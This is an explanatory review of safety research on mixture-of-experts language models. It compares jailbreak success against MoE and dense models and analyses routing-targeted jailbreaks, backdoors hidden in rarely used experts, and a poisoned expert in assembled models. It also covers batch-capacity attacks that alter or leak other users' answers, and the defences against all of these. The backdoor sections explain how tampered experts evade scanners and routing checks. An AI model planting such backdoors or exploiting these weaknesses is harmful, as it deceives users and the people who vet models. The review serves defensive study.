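Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3.3 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its roughly 32 billion. A model that does about a tenth of the computation may be worse at recognizing a disguised harmful request, whether or not it has experts.

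Evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) cites a study in which most small models were less safe than large ones, and size mattered more under jailbreaks than under direct requests. That pattern alone could produce Lai and colleagues' result. But the 2026 paper also cites results for a family of models distilled from DeepSeek (trained to imitate its output), where one attack's success rate rose from about 33 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent at 32 billion.

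*SafeStart* (2026) comes closer to varying active parameters alone. It examines servers that save time by running fewer experts per token than the model was trained to use, and it treats the resulting loss of safety as something the server should repair. But running fewer experts also disturbs a trained model, so this doesn't show how a model trained with fewer active parameters would behave.

The two Qwen3 models also learned to refuse through different training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the developers put Qwen3-32B through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but trained Qwen3-30B-A3B mainly to imitate larger Qwen3 models. Differences in training can easily produce a gap of more than 20 points. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared the dense model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1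 that had the same architecture. Under one kind of prompt attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 7.9 per cent for the original and 58.6 per cent for the distilled version.

The choice of jailbreaks also matters, because Li and colleagues found that different models are weak against different techniques. Lai and colleagues used requests that had been paraphrased, reframed or altered with adversarial text, and a different set of jailbreaks might have narrowed or reversed the gap. They also counted refusals rather than harmful answers, so a small model that misunderstood a disguised request and gave an irrelevant answer would have looked less safe.

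*SAFEX* includes two more pairs, but neither is as well matched. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat has 14.3 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion per token, while its dense counterpart has 32 billion and uses all of them for every token. In the other pair, Mixtral has more parameters than the dense Mistral-7B, both in total and per token.

### Closer comparisons

Li and colleagues tested the same two Qwen3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreak versions. They also tested the dense Qwen3-8B, which is closer to the MoE model in active parameters. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse more supportively, compares a newer pair of models from one family on reworded SORRY-Bench requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model failed to refuse (*SAFEX*) or answered harmfully (the other studies).

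| Study and setting | Dense model | Dense result | MoE model | MoE result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFEX*, jailbreaks | Qwen3-32B | 35.2% | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.8% |
| Li and colleagues, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B | 21.9% | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4% |
| Li and colleagues, reasoning on | Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4% |
| Li and colleagues, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% |
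| Li and colleagues, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% |
| *PsychoSafe*, default prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | 25.4% | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9% |
| *PsychoSafe*, alternative prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | 19.0% | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 17.7% |

Li and colleagues tested the same pair of models as *SAFEX* and found the MoE model slightly safer with reasoning off and clearly safer with it on. With reasoning on, they counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. The MoE model is still safer when only final answers are counted, with 9.3 per cent harmful against 13.3 per cent for the dense model. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on the test, but this doesn't show that Lai and colleagues' measurements were wrong, because the two studies used different requests, jailbreaks and judges.

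The *PsychoSafe* pair is nearly tied overall. The one exception is requests written in a simple cipher, where the MoE model complied with 12.9 per cent and the dense one with 4.7 per cent. Perhaps ciphered text reaches experts that safety training hardly touched, but the MoE model may just be better at decoding the requests, which a model must do before it can comply. With so many kinds of rewording tested, one outlier is weak evidence either way.

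*PsychoSafe* also gave both models the same additional refusal training, which removes one difference between them. Afterwards, the MoE model complied in 25 of 22,971 tests and the dense model in 9. Both rates are so close to zero that the architecture can have made little difference. On XSTest, under one of the prompts, the trained MoE model handled 41.0 per cent of the unsafe requests safely, compared with 26.5 per cent for the trained dense model.

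The three safest of the 32 models in Li and colleagues' study were MoE models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. But the dense Gemma 3 models did better than several large MoE models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B. Models with the same architecture could also differ widely. On one harder version of SorryBench, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an attack success rate of 16.8 per cent, while a later reasoning version had 2.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that the effect of the MoE design on safety "still remains unclear".

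Another apparent counterexample comes from text diffusion models, which fill in many words of a reply at once and refine them. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the only MoE model refused 99 per cent of direct harmful requests, while three dense models refused 60 to 80 per cent. As in *SAFEX*, the models also differed in training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

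*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest internal value in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 14 times smaller than in its dense counterpart. It calls the comparison "observational rather than causal" because it covers only two pairs of mixture-of-experts and dense models, whose training may have differed in hidden ways. The same caution applies to a 20-point difference in refusals between such models.

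A convincing test would train an MoE model and two dense ones, one matching its active parameter count and the other its total parameter count, and give all three the same refusal training. No one appears to have run this test, though Muennighoff and colleagues made a similar comparison of training efficiency.

### An older result from image models

Three years before *SAFEX*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about image classifiers in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*. They asked whether MoE models are harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Earlier theory had shown that a function with more parameters can fit the same data while being less sensitive to its input. An MoE model adds parameters with little extra computation, so it might gain this robustness.

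They measured sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a linear function f(x) = w · x, this is the length of w. Suppose the training data fall into E groups that lie in directions at right angles to each other, and a fixed router sends each group to its own linear expert. The dense solution w\* and the expert solutions wᵢ\* then satisfy

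‖w\*‖ ≥ √(Σ ‖wᵢ\*‖²)

With two experts, w₁\* = (1, 0) and w₂\* = (0, 1), the dense model needs w\* = (1, 1), which has length 1.41, while each expert's vector has length 1. With E experts whose vectors have equal length, each expert is less sensitive than the dense model by a factor of √E. The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap, and it can reverse.

The router adds a danger of its own. For two experts that receive equal weight, the extra sensitivity is

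¼ · |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the vectors that the router uses to score them. This is small if the experts agree near the boundary between them. If one pushed strongly towards refusal and the other did not, a slight rewording near that boundary could change the reply.

In the experiments, the MoE classifier used 2 of 32 experts in every other feed-forward block. It made fewer errors than the basic dense classifier over a wide range of attack strengths, but used about 40 per cent more computation (12.4 billion operations per image against 8.9 billion). A dense model needed to be larger to match it, and used 17.9 billion. On the original training task, adding experts helped up to 16. After fine-tuning on a standard image test, going beyond two made little difference.

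These results don't carry over directly to refusals. The attacks changed each pixel slightly, whereas a jailbreak may rewrite the whole request. The theorem assumes linear experts and fixed routing. More importantly, all the experts in the image model learned the task under attack. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts near a routing boundary give similar outputs, but similar refusal behavior is less likely if safety training reached some experts much more than others.

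The image study and *SAFEX* could also both be right, because they match MoE and dense models differently. Puigcerver and colleagues compared models that use roughly similar computation, so the MoE model had many more parameters, while Lai and colleagues compared models with similar total parameters, so the MoE model did far less computation. An MoE model could be more robust than a dense model that uses the same amount of computation, yet less robust than one that takes up the same memory.

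### Does a change of routing explain a successful jailbreak?

Lai and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts activate different experts than plain requests do, which they interpret as evidence that safety depends on particular experts. But rewording a request changes its apparent topic and style, and routing depends largely on these. A harmful request rewritten as a story would probably reach different experts even if the model still refused it. The story might also keep attention and every later layer from detecting the harm, which could cause the safety failure even if routing played no part.

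A successful jailbreak can also cause the routing change, because Lai and colleagues' activation counts include the reply, and the model then writes an answer instead of a refusal.

Routing changes can be a misleading sign of vulnerability. In the image study, a stronger attack changed up to about half of the expert choices in one layer, yet the MoE model kept its advantage over the dense one.

Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by rewording harmless requests in the same style as the jailbreaks and comparing the changes in routing. If, to use invented numbers, a jailbreak style changed 30 per cent of expert choices on harmful requests and 27 per cent on harmless ones, only the 3-point difference would need an explanation involving harm. Researchers could also compare successful and failed jailbreaks of the same style, counting only prompt tokens. If the routing changed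 equally in both, the change would not explain why some worked.

Testing whether routing changes cause jailbreaks to succeed requires changing the routing without changing the text. Researchers could run a successful jailbreak through the experts that the model chose for the plain request, and check whether the model refuses again. They could also run the plain request through the experts chosen for the jailbreak, and check whether the model complies. Rewording a request changes its tokens, so the routes can't be matched token by token. If a jailbreak instead adds text around the original request, the routes can be matched for the tokens that both prompts share. Both tests need a control that changes the routing randomly by the same amount.

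### Can text aimed at the router transfer to other models?

Two studies from May 2026 claim that text alone can exploit routing. *RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight MoE models and reports transfer to five related open-weight versions, but not to hosted services. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight MoE models and reports limited transfer to six hosted services, mostly from the same model families.

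The results on hosted services suggest that routing contributes little to the attack's success. Averaged over both test sets, plain harmful requests succeeded about 1.5 per cent of the time and the routing-based attack about 4 per cent. An existing text attack succeeded about 35 per cent of the time alone and about 40 per cent when combined with the routing-based attack. The paper highlights a rise from 20.8 to 39.7 per cent, but the lower figure is an average over four earlier attacks, including one that almost never transferred.

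The remaining gain of about five points varies across services. On the four services that best resisted the existing attack, the attack success rate rose from about 7 to 14 per cent. The reported percentages imply test sets of 50 and 60 requests, so one request changes a score by about 2 points. Replies from hosted models can also vary between runs, as *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* notes.

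Outsiders can't see which experts a hosted model selects, so Fei and colleagues couldn't check whether the text changed its routing. One of their six targets, Phi-4, is a dense model according to Microsoft, so it has no router. The routing-based attack still raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 0 to 6 per cent on one test set, or about three requests. That small gain must have come from something else about the text.

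The open-weight experiments, where routing is visible, also suggest that mechanisms other than routing contribute. Fei and colleagues found that some ordinary text attacks moved the routing further in the intended direction but succeeded less often. Xu and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 69.3 per cent, up from 7.1 without an attack. It fell to 29.1 per cent when they removed the part of their method that doesn't target routing. In Hunyuan-A13B, the attack failed to produce the intended early shift away from "safety" experts, yet its ASR was 72.2 per cent. They suggest that the shift came later, during the reply, but a shift at that stage could also result from the model having begun to comply.

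An attack's transfer between related models is also weak evidence that it works through routing. A fine-tuned model usually inherits most of its weights, including those for attention, from the original model, so text that exploits any shared weakness could work on both. Testing the same text on a dense model from the same family would help show how much of the effect depends on a router. It would also help to test text prepared the same way but aimed at randomly chosen experts. If that text transferred equally well, the choice of experts would not explain the success.

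## Can a backdoor hide in experts that are rarely used?

Unlike a jailbreak prompt, a backdoor requires an attacker to change the model's weights before the victim installs it. The altered model behaves normally until a chosen signal appears in the input. For any given kind of text, an MoE model's router leaves some experts almost unused, which seems to make them a natural place to hide a backdoor. Researchers have put working backdoors in such experts, but their own comparisons suggest that busier experts would work nearly as well.

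### How to judge a backdoor, and who could plant one

A successful backdoor must not change the model's ordinary behaviour. Researchers check this by measuring clean accuracy, the model's score on inputs without the signal, and comparing it with the score of a copy fine-tuned on the same data without the tampered examples. They also measure how often the model shows the planted behaviour on inputs that contain the signal. Backdoor papers call this the attack success rate, but "backdoor success rate" is a clearer name because the figure doesn't measure whether the model answers harmful requests.

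The two figures need to be read together. When Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, applied an older weight-editing method to Mixtral, the backdoor succeeded on 98.7 per cent of film reviews containing the signal, but clean accuracy was 50.7 per cent, against 97.0 per cent for the clean copy. The task was to label each review positive or negative, so the edited model did about as well as one that gives every review the same label, and anyone who tested it would notice that it was broken.

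The most obvious attacker is whoever publishes the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes it with white-box access and uploads the result as an improved version. They cite earlier work that found a probably backdoored language model among public checkpoints, so the scenario isn't purely theoretical.

The supplier of a single expert has less control. Some developers build an MoE model from separately fine-tuned dense models. They turn the feed-forward blocks of each model into an expert and train new routers to choose among the experts. The supplier of one of those dense models never sees the routers.

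### Why little-used experts look like a good place

An expert that the router rarely selects contributes little to ordinary test results, so damage or tampering there should be hard to notice. Later training should also change it little, because an expert gets no gradient from tokens that the router sends elsewhere. Earlier backdoors exploited dormant neurons and rarely updated weights in dense networks, but in an MoE model whole experts can sit idle.

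The experts in the *BADMOE* experiments were used more often than this suggests. Wang and colleagues chose two experts in one layer that the router seldom used on the target task, then measured how often it selected them on ordinary instructions. In OLMoE, the two experts processed 0.3 and 1.9 per cent of tokens, against an average of 12.5 per cent. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, each processed about 3 per cent, against an average of 9.4 per cent. In Mixtral, they processed 20 and 22 per cent, against an average of 25 per cent.

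Even the least used of these experts would process about 300 tokens in a test of 100,000 tokens. Ordinary tests therefore do run these experts, but they miss the backdoor because the test inputs don't contain its trigger.

### What a tampered expert has to do

Suppose an attacker changes some experts, and the change alters the output of expert i on a token by Δᵢ(x). If the token's representation and routing stay the same, the layer's output changes by

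Δy = Σ gᵢ · Δᵢ(x), summing over the tampered experts that the router selects

If the router selects none of the tampered experts, the layer's output does not change. More generally, Wang and colleagues derive the bound ‖Δy‖ ≤ Γ · m, where Δy is the change in the layer's output, m is the total routing weight on the tampered experts, and Γ is the largest change in any one of their outputs. A tampered expert with a small routing weight can therefore have a large effect only if its own output changes a great deal.

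In the example from the first section, experts A to D had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the router picked A and B. If C is the tampered expert, the signal must raise its score above 1.0 to displace B. At a score of 1.1, C would get a weight of 0.29 and A would get 0.71, so C's output would have to be about 2.5 times as large as A's to contribute equally. Any shared experts also add their own output, and later layers may weaken or counteract C's effect.

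Wang and colleagues found that, in every model, the signal made the router select at least one tampered expert more often or made that expert's output larger. Averaged over whole prompts, the tampered pair's share of the layer's output rose from 0.5 to 4.2 per cent in OLMoE, from 0.8 to 3.3 per cent in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and from 24.4 to 27.1 per cent in Mixtral. These averages may understate the pair's influence on the reply, because most tokens in a prompt are not part of the signal. When selected, one tampered expert in DeepSeek-MoE-16B produced an output 15 times as large on prompts with the signal as on prompts without it. The tampered experts seem to dominate at only a few tokens.

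A further experiment tested whether the backdoor depended on these experts. With the signal present, the backdoor succeeded on 196 to 199 of 200 inputs, depending on the model. Replacing the tampered experts' weights with clean ones, or setting their outputs to zero, reduced this to 0 of 200 in all three models. The same changes to an equal number of other experts had almost no effect. This kind of control, which the *SAFEX* masking experiments lacked, makes the causal claim much stronger.

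However, sending ordinary text through the tampered experts never produced the planted behaviour. The experts must also receive a representation that contains the signal. Attention helps produce that representation, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned attention along with the two experts, so the backdoor isn't only in the experts.

### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues ran six tests on each of the three models. Four involved classifying text by sentiment, topic or emotion, and two involved writing replies to instructions. The backdoor's success rate, averaged over three runs, was between 97.8 and 100 per cent on every test except emotion classification. On that test, it averaged 61.6 per cent in Mixtral, 76.3 in OLMoE and 92.6 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and the rates for Mixtral and OLMoE varied by almost 20 points between runs.

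Clean accuracy was at most 0.7 points below that of the clean copy. The researchers also gave each model 2,464 inputs without the signal, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages. The planted behaviour appeared once in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and never in the other two.

By these criteria the backdoors worked, but each produced only a fixed label or a fixed kind of reply on a task chosen in advance. The experiments don't show that an attacker could use a few experts to control a model's behaviour more flexibly. The largest model tested, Mixtral, is also small by current standards.

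### Does the expert need to be rare?

The best evidence comes from the same paper, in which Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on experts with low, medium and high use on the target task, and on randomly chosen experts. The table gives the backdoor success rate.

| Experts tampered with | Mixtral, writing | OLMoE, writing | Mixtral, news topics | OLMoE, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
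| Middling | 96.2% | 74.7% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Most used | 84.5% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Random | 80.8% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 98.4% |

Tampering with the least-used experts gave the highest success rate in three of four cases, but tampering with the most-used ones still worked at least 84 per cent of the time. The success rate did not change steadily with use either. Moderately used experts gave a higher rate than the most-used ones in Mixtral's writing test and a much lower one in OLMoE's. Replies to ordinary inputs were about equally good whichever experts the researchers chose. If choosing rarely used experts protected normal behaviour, tampering with the most-used ones should have made these replies visibly worse.

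Wang and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor needs experts that are rarely used on every task. They picked two OLMoE experts that the router seldom used on the target task but used more than any others for summarising conversations, where they processed 72 and 55 per cent of tokens. The backdoor succeeded on 499 of 500 inputs, and the model's summaries were as good as the clean copy's. An expert can therefore contain a backdoor even if it is one of the busiest in its layer on some texts.

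In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor without relying on idle experts. They chose the experts that were most sensitive to the planted signal during training and sent inputs containing the signal only to those experts. On two classification tasks in three models (Switch Transformer, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B), the backdoor succeeded 90.4 to 100 per cent of the time. On two writing tasks, it succeeded 52.9 to 100 per cent of the time.

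The backdoors preserved normal behaviour less well. On news topics, accuracy fell from 88.9 to 75.0 per cent in the Qwen model and from 63.6 to 54.2 per cent in the DeepSeek model. On long answers to questions, it fell from 100 per cent to 59.4 per cent in Qwen and 66.7 per cent in DeepSeek. In Switch Transformer, accuracy fell on only one of the four tasks, by about 4 points.

Choosing sensitive experts also mattered less than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They tested sentiment classification in Switch Transformer, which has eight experts per block. Restricting inputs that contained the signal to the chosen experts gave a success rate of 90.4 per cent, compared with 53.4 and 42.0 per cent for two random sets, and they conclude that the choice is crucial. But when these inputs could use all eight experts as usual, the rate was still 87.0 per cent and clean accuracy was slightly higher. The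 gap between the chosen and random sets therefore came mostly from the random sets weakening the backdoor.

According to Wang and colleagues, the method needs control over routing while the finished model runs, which someone who only publishes weights doesn't have. When they tested an adapted version with ordinary routing, it succeeded at most 15.7 per cent of the time. That is a large drop, though a rival group made the adaptation and it may not have been the best possible.

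### Would an ordinary backdoor do the same in a dense model?

Both groups compared their methods with ordinary backdoors, which pair a simple signal with tampered training examples and don't target routing. They trained these backdoors in the same MoE models, so the results can't show whether MoE models are easier to backdoor than dense ones.

Ordinary backdoor methods also did well. On the writing tasks, Wang and colleagues' method scored between 0.9 points lower and 8.0 points higher than the best of them, and the researchers don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. Fine-tuning all the experts with a simple signal gave success rates of 98 per cent in Mixtral and 100 per cent in OLMoE, so the backdoor didn't have to be concentrated in two experts to work.

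In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ordinary backdoors damaged clean accuracy much more than their own method did. One lowered it by 10 to 36 points on the classification tasks. Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor of the same type and found a loss of at most 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues altered a far larger share of the training examples, which probably explains most of the damage and makes their own method's advantage hard to interpret.

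A real difference is more likely in resistance to defences. The table shows results from a single run with Mixtral on one writing task. A language model graded the quality of replies to ordinary inputs on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Defence | Success of three ordinary backdoors | Success of the *BADMOE* backdoor | Reply quality of the *BADMOE* model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5–99.0% | 100.0% | 5.89 |
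| Deleting unusual words from the input | 36.5–67.0% | 96.0% | 5.08 |
| Retraining on clean data | 76.0–90.0% | 98.5% | 5.96 |
| General pruning of weights | 11.0–82.0% | 85.5% | 5.50 |
| Training for consistency between layers | 0.0–36.0% | 81.5% | 5.31 |

*BADMOE* attributes its backdoor's survival to how few updates little-used experts receive. The comparison doesn't support this explanation, because Wang and colleagues put the ordinary backdoors in the same experts and designed the test so that only the signal differed. In a separate test of the word filter, hiding the backdoor in particular experts made no clear difference. An inconspicuous signal survived and a conspicuous one mostly didn't, whether the researchers had fine-tuned two experts or all of them.

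Mixtral is also a poor model for testing the gradient argument, since its tampered experts each processed about a fifth of ordinary tokens and would have received plenty of updates. A better test would plant the same backdoor in OLMoE's most-used experts, in its least-used experts and in a dense model of similar ability, then count how many clean examples it takes to remove each. If the least-used experts needed many more, rare use would help a backdoor persist, even though a backdoor can succeed without it.

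### Can a defender find the tampered experts?

Running broad text through the model and looking for experts with unusual activation frequencies can miss a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried this under conditions that favour the defender, with 800 inputs that all contained the signal, and the tampered experts were still used less than the median expert. In OLMoE, on a different set of prompts, the signal raised one tampered expert's frequency from 1.9 to 7.8 per cent, which is still below the average of 12.5 per cent. If only one input in a hundred contained the signal, that expert's overall frequency would rise from 1.87 to 1.93 per cent, a change too small to notice.

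Looking for rare experts doesn't help much either, because the tampered ones may be busy on the texts that the defender happens to choose.

A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can look for unusual routing instead. Wang and colleagues compared a backdoored Mixtral with the original, and did the same for a harmlessly fine-tuned Mixtral. They asked how well each measurement separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Changes in the router's probabilities scored 0.43, and changes in which experts it selected scored 0.49. Both are useless, which isn't surprising, because the attack left the router's weights unchanged. (An attacker could also tamper with the router itself, which the next section covers.)

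Changes in the size of the experts' outputs scored 0.88. A threshold that flagged 1 per cent of prompts for the harmless model flagged 55 per cent for the backdoored one. A single prompt is weak evidence, but a defender can run hundreds. Out of 200 prompts, this threshold would flag about 110 for the backdoored model and 2 for the harmless one. However, the test covered only one model and one task, and harmless fine-tuning for a different purpose might change output sizes as much as the backdoor did.

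Comparing the weights directly showed which two experts had changed, but not whether the change was malicious, because the harmless fine-tuning had altered weights by almost exactly as much (median ratio 1.001).

Spotting the signal in incoming text is harder still. A measure combining routing and output size scored only 0.58 at separating inputs with the signal from those without it. Grouping inputs by the model's internal representations failed when 1 to 5 per cent of the inputs contained the signal, but was reliable at 10 per cent or more. An attacker who uses the signal sparingly would stay below that level.

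An existing scanner for backdoored language models missed the backdoor in all six trials. In OLMoE, it gave the clean model a higher suspicion score than the backdoored one on all three tasks, so a lower threshold would not have helped.

### What does removal cost?

*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes pruning combined with fine-tuning as more effective than older removal methods used separately. In an MoE model, the natural way to prune is to delete whole experts that the router seldom selects for clean text. Wang and colleagues tested this and a milder defence that masks the least-used experts in each layer and lets the router pick replacements. Neither defence requires knowing the signal or having a trusted copy of the model.

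| Model and defence | Backdoor success | Reply quality (1–10) | Summarising score | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no defence | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, experts deleted | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, experts masked | 18.0% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, no defence | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, experts deleted | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
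| OLMoE, experts masked | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

Deleting experts removed the backdoor but also ruined the model. The researchers deleted far more than the idle experts. They removed every expert with an activation frequency below the model's average, which is 25 per cent in Mixtral and 12.5 per cent in OLMoE. Deleting so many experts from every layer is bound to harm the model badly, and removing only the few least-used ones might do far less harm.

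Masking a quarter of the experts in each Mixtral layer and an eighth in each OLMoE layer reduced performance less than the other defence did, but Mixtral still lost 18.5 points on product classification. Both defences also assume that the backdoor is in little-used experts. Tampering with the busiest experts worked nearly as well, so either defence may fail if an attacker chooses those instead.

Retraining on clean data preserves more of the model's ability but removes less of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues retrained the backdoored Mixtral with three passes over 4,000 clean examples, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and the backdoor still succeeded on 92.5 per cent of inputs with the signal. They did not test retraining all the weights or preference optimisation, either of which might work better. Zhao and colleagues retrained Switch Transformer on clean data, which reduced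 their backdoor's success rate by 7 to 16 points but also lowered clean accuracy by up to 17 points.

Restoring the tampered experts from a clean copy is the most promising repair. It reduced backdoor success to zero, and comparing weights can show which experts to restore. But the comparison also picks out experts that changed for legitimate reasons. Restoring them all might discard much of the fine-tuning, which is usually why someone downloads a fine-tuned model.

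### One bad expert in an assembled model

*MOEVIL*, a paper by Kim, Na and colleagues from a 2025 security conference, studies an attacker who supplies a single expert. The poisoned expert makes the assembled model answer harmful requests in general, without a trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. It also doesn't rely on being rarely used, since the attack works only if the routers select the poisoned expert often.

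Kim and colleagues built MoE models from four versions of a small Llama or Qwen model, fine-tuned for mathematics, code, reasoning and medicine respectively. With one poisoned expert, the Llama model answered 79.4 per cent of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.6 per cent, and the Qwen model answered 64.0 per cent, up from 2.5 per cent. General ability barely changed in the Llama model and fell by about 3 per cent in the Qwen model.

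*MOEVIL* also provides a rare comparison with dense models, in which the MoE design was more resistant to poisoning. The poisoned Llama expert answered 96.5 per cent of harmful requests when run alone as a dense model, more than the assembled model did. Two ordinary poisoning methods produced similar rates in the dense model, but only 0.8 and 51.9 per cent after assembly, because the safe experts diluted the poisoned one's influence. Adding two more safe experts to the assembled model reduced the strongest attack's rate from 79.4 to 54.6 per cent.

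Because the attack needs no signal, a developer could catch it by testing each supplied model on an ordinary set of harmful requests before combining the models. A model that answers 96.5 per cent of them is easy to reject. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such vetting could solve the problem, but object that many useful public models are unsafe without being malicious, so rejecting them all would leave developers with fewer experts to choose from. An expert whose backdoor does need a signal would pass the same test, since it would refuse normally until the signal appeared.

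Kim and colleagues tested two ways to repair the assembled model. Safety training that changed only the routers worked well against one poisoned expert but largely failed against two or more. It leaves the harmful weights in place, a weakness it shares with safety fine-tuning that bypasses an expert. Training some of the expert layers as well worked much better against two or three poisoned experts, but required adjusting 3,512 times as many parameters.

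The other repair adapted the attack's method to make one of the remaining experts attract harmful requests and refuse them. This lowered the Llama model's rate from 79.4 to 29.8 per cent, with almost no loss of ability. But the defender needed to know how the attack worked and used the same set of harmful requests as the attacker, so a real developer would probably do worse.

### Checking where the weights came from

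Wang and colleagues recommend verifying a checkpoint's origin and integrity before using it. The usual tool is a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. It is easy to compute and would reveal a tampered copy passed off as the original developer's release. They discuss checksums but do not report testing them, though there is little to test because a checksum reliably detects any change to the file.

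A checksum can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher inserted. A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the original, so its checksum confirms only that the download matches what the publisher uploaded. The recipient would also need a record of the data and training that produced the changes, ideally with enough detail to repeat the training and compare the result. An assembled model would need a separate record for every expert.

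## Can the router itself be poisoned or overloaded?

In *BADMOE*, the attacker changed two experts and left the router's weights alone. An attacker could also tamper with the router, or leave the model untouched and send it text that the router distributes badly. Because the router determines which hardware does the work as well as which experts process a token, an attack can slow or stop the service or let one customer learn part of another's prompt, in addition to causing wrong or unsafe answers. Researchers have shown customers altering or reading each other's text only in artificial set-ups, but they have measured slower service on ordinary serving software.

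### When an expert runs out of places

Some servers limit how many tokens each expert may take from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, write this limit, the expert capacity, as

capacity = k · C · N / n

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts in the layer, k is the number of experts per token, and C is a capacity factor that sets the amount of slack. With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1, each expert has 128 places. If 200 tokens want the same expert, 72 of them lose its computation. A factor of 2 gives each expert 256 places, and none of the 200 lose out.

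A token whose assigned expert is full still continues through the model. With one expert per token, its representation skips the experts in that layer and passes through unchanged (y = x). With two experts per token, the other expert may still process it. Some implementations instead send the token to an expert with room.

Unlike masking an expert, skipping one brings in no replacement. If that expert normally pushes the model towards refusing, skipping it could in principle weaken a refusal. Hayes and colleagues tested arithmetic, so their results don't show whether this happens.

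### One customer's tokens and another's answer

The usual rule assigns tokens to experts in batch order, handling all first choices before any second choices. Experts are therefore more likely to be full for a request near the end of the batch, and its answer can depend on what other people have sent. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* appears to be the first paper to demonstrate this.

Hayes and colleagues tested an attack on Mixtral using a batch of eight 12-token requests. One request was a simple sum, and the attacker controlled the other seven. The attacker's tokens eventually filled an expert that the sum needed, and a wrong answer became the most likely one. A small shift was enough, because the correct answer had started with a probability of only 25.9 per cent, against about 20 per cent for the wrong one. The same batch changed the answer to one of two other sums, and the correct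 answer's probability fell by less than 2 points in both cases.

The attack has demanding preconditions. The server must limit each expert's capacity and assign places in a way that depends on the batch. The attacker's requests must also share a batch with the victim's request. In this experiment the victim's request came last in the batch, and the attack failed when it came first. The attacker also needed to see the model's output probabilities.

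The attack failed without a capacity limit, and Mixtral sets none by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one. The attack succeeded with capacity factors of 0.8 and 1.6 but not with 2 or more. At a factor of 4, every expert in this set-up had room for the whole batch. The researchers say it is unclear whether such attacks are a practical risk to deployed models.

Hayes and colleagues propose three remedies for servers that need to limit how many tokens each expert accepts: random batch order, more spare capacity for each expert, and sampling experts in proportion to the router's probabilities instead of always taking the top few. Each one stopped their attack, but they don't claim that any of them guarantees protection. Random order makes it harder for an attacker to control whose tokens lose their place, but it doesn't stop one request from affecting another. In a batch of eight,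 the victim would still come last one time in eight. Sampling could make ordinary answers worse because it sends some tokens to experts that the router scored lower. For sensitive requests, they suggest running the batch twice in different orders and investigating if the answers differ significantly.

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in a cut-down model that this kind of dependence can also leak another user's prompt if experts choose their tokens from a shared batch. They call the attack currently infeasible against real systems.

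### Do current servers still drop tokens?

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, don't appear to drop tokens in their standard set-ups. vLLM's documentation page *Expert Parallel Deployment* lists no capacity limit or option to drop tokens, though it doesn't explicitly rule it out.

LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two load balancers. Both leave the router's choice of experts unchanged and change only which device does the work. One splits an expert's tokens among identical copies of that expert. The split loads must add up to the original total, so this balancer can't drop a token. That guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the server, and a company running its own serving software could still set a capacity limit without its customers knowing.

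If an expert has no token limit, it has to process every token the router sends it. Customers then have one less way to affect each other's answers, but they can still delay each other.

### Why one busy device delays the whole batch

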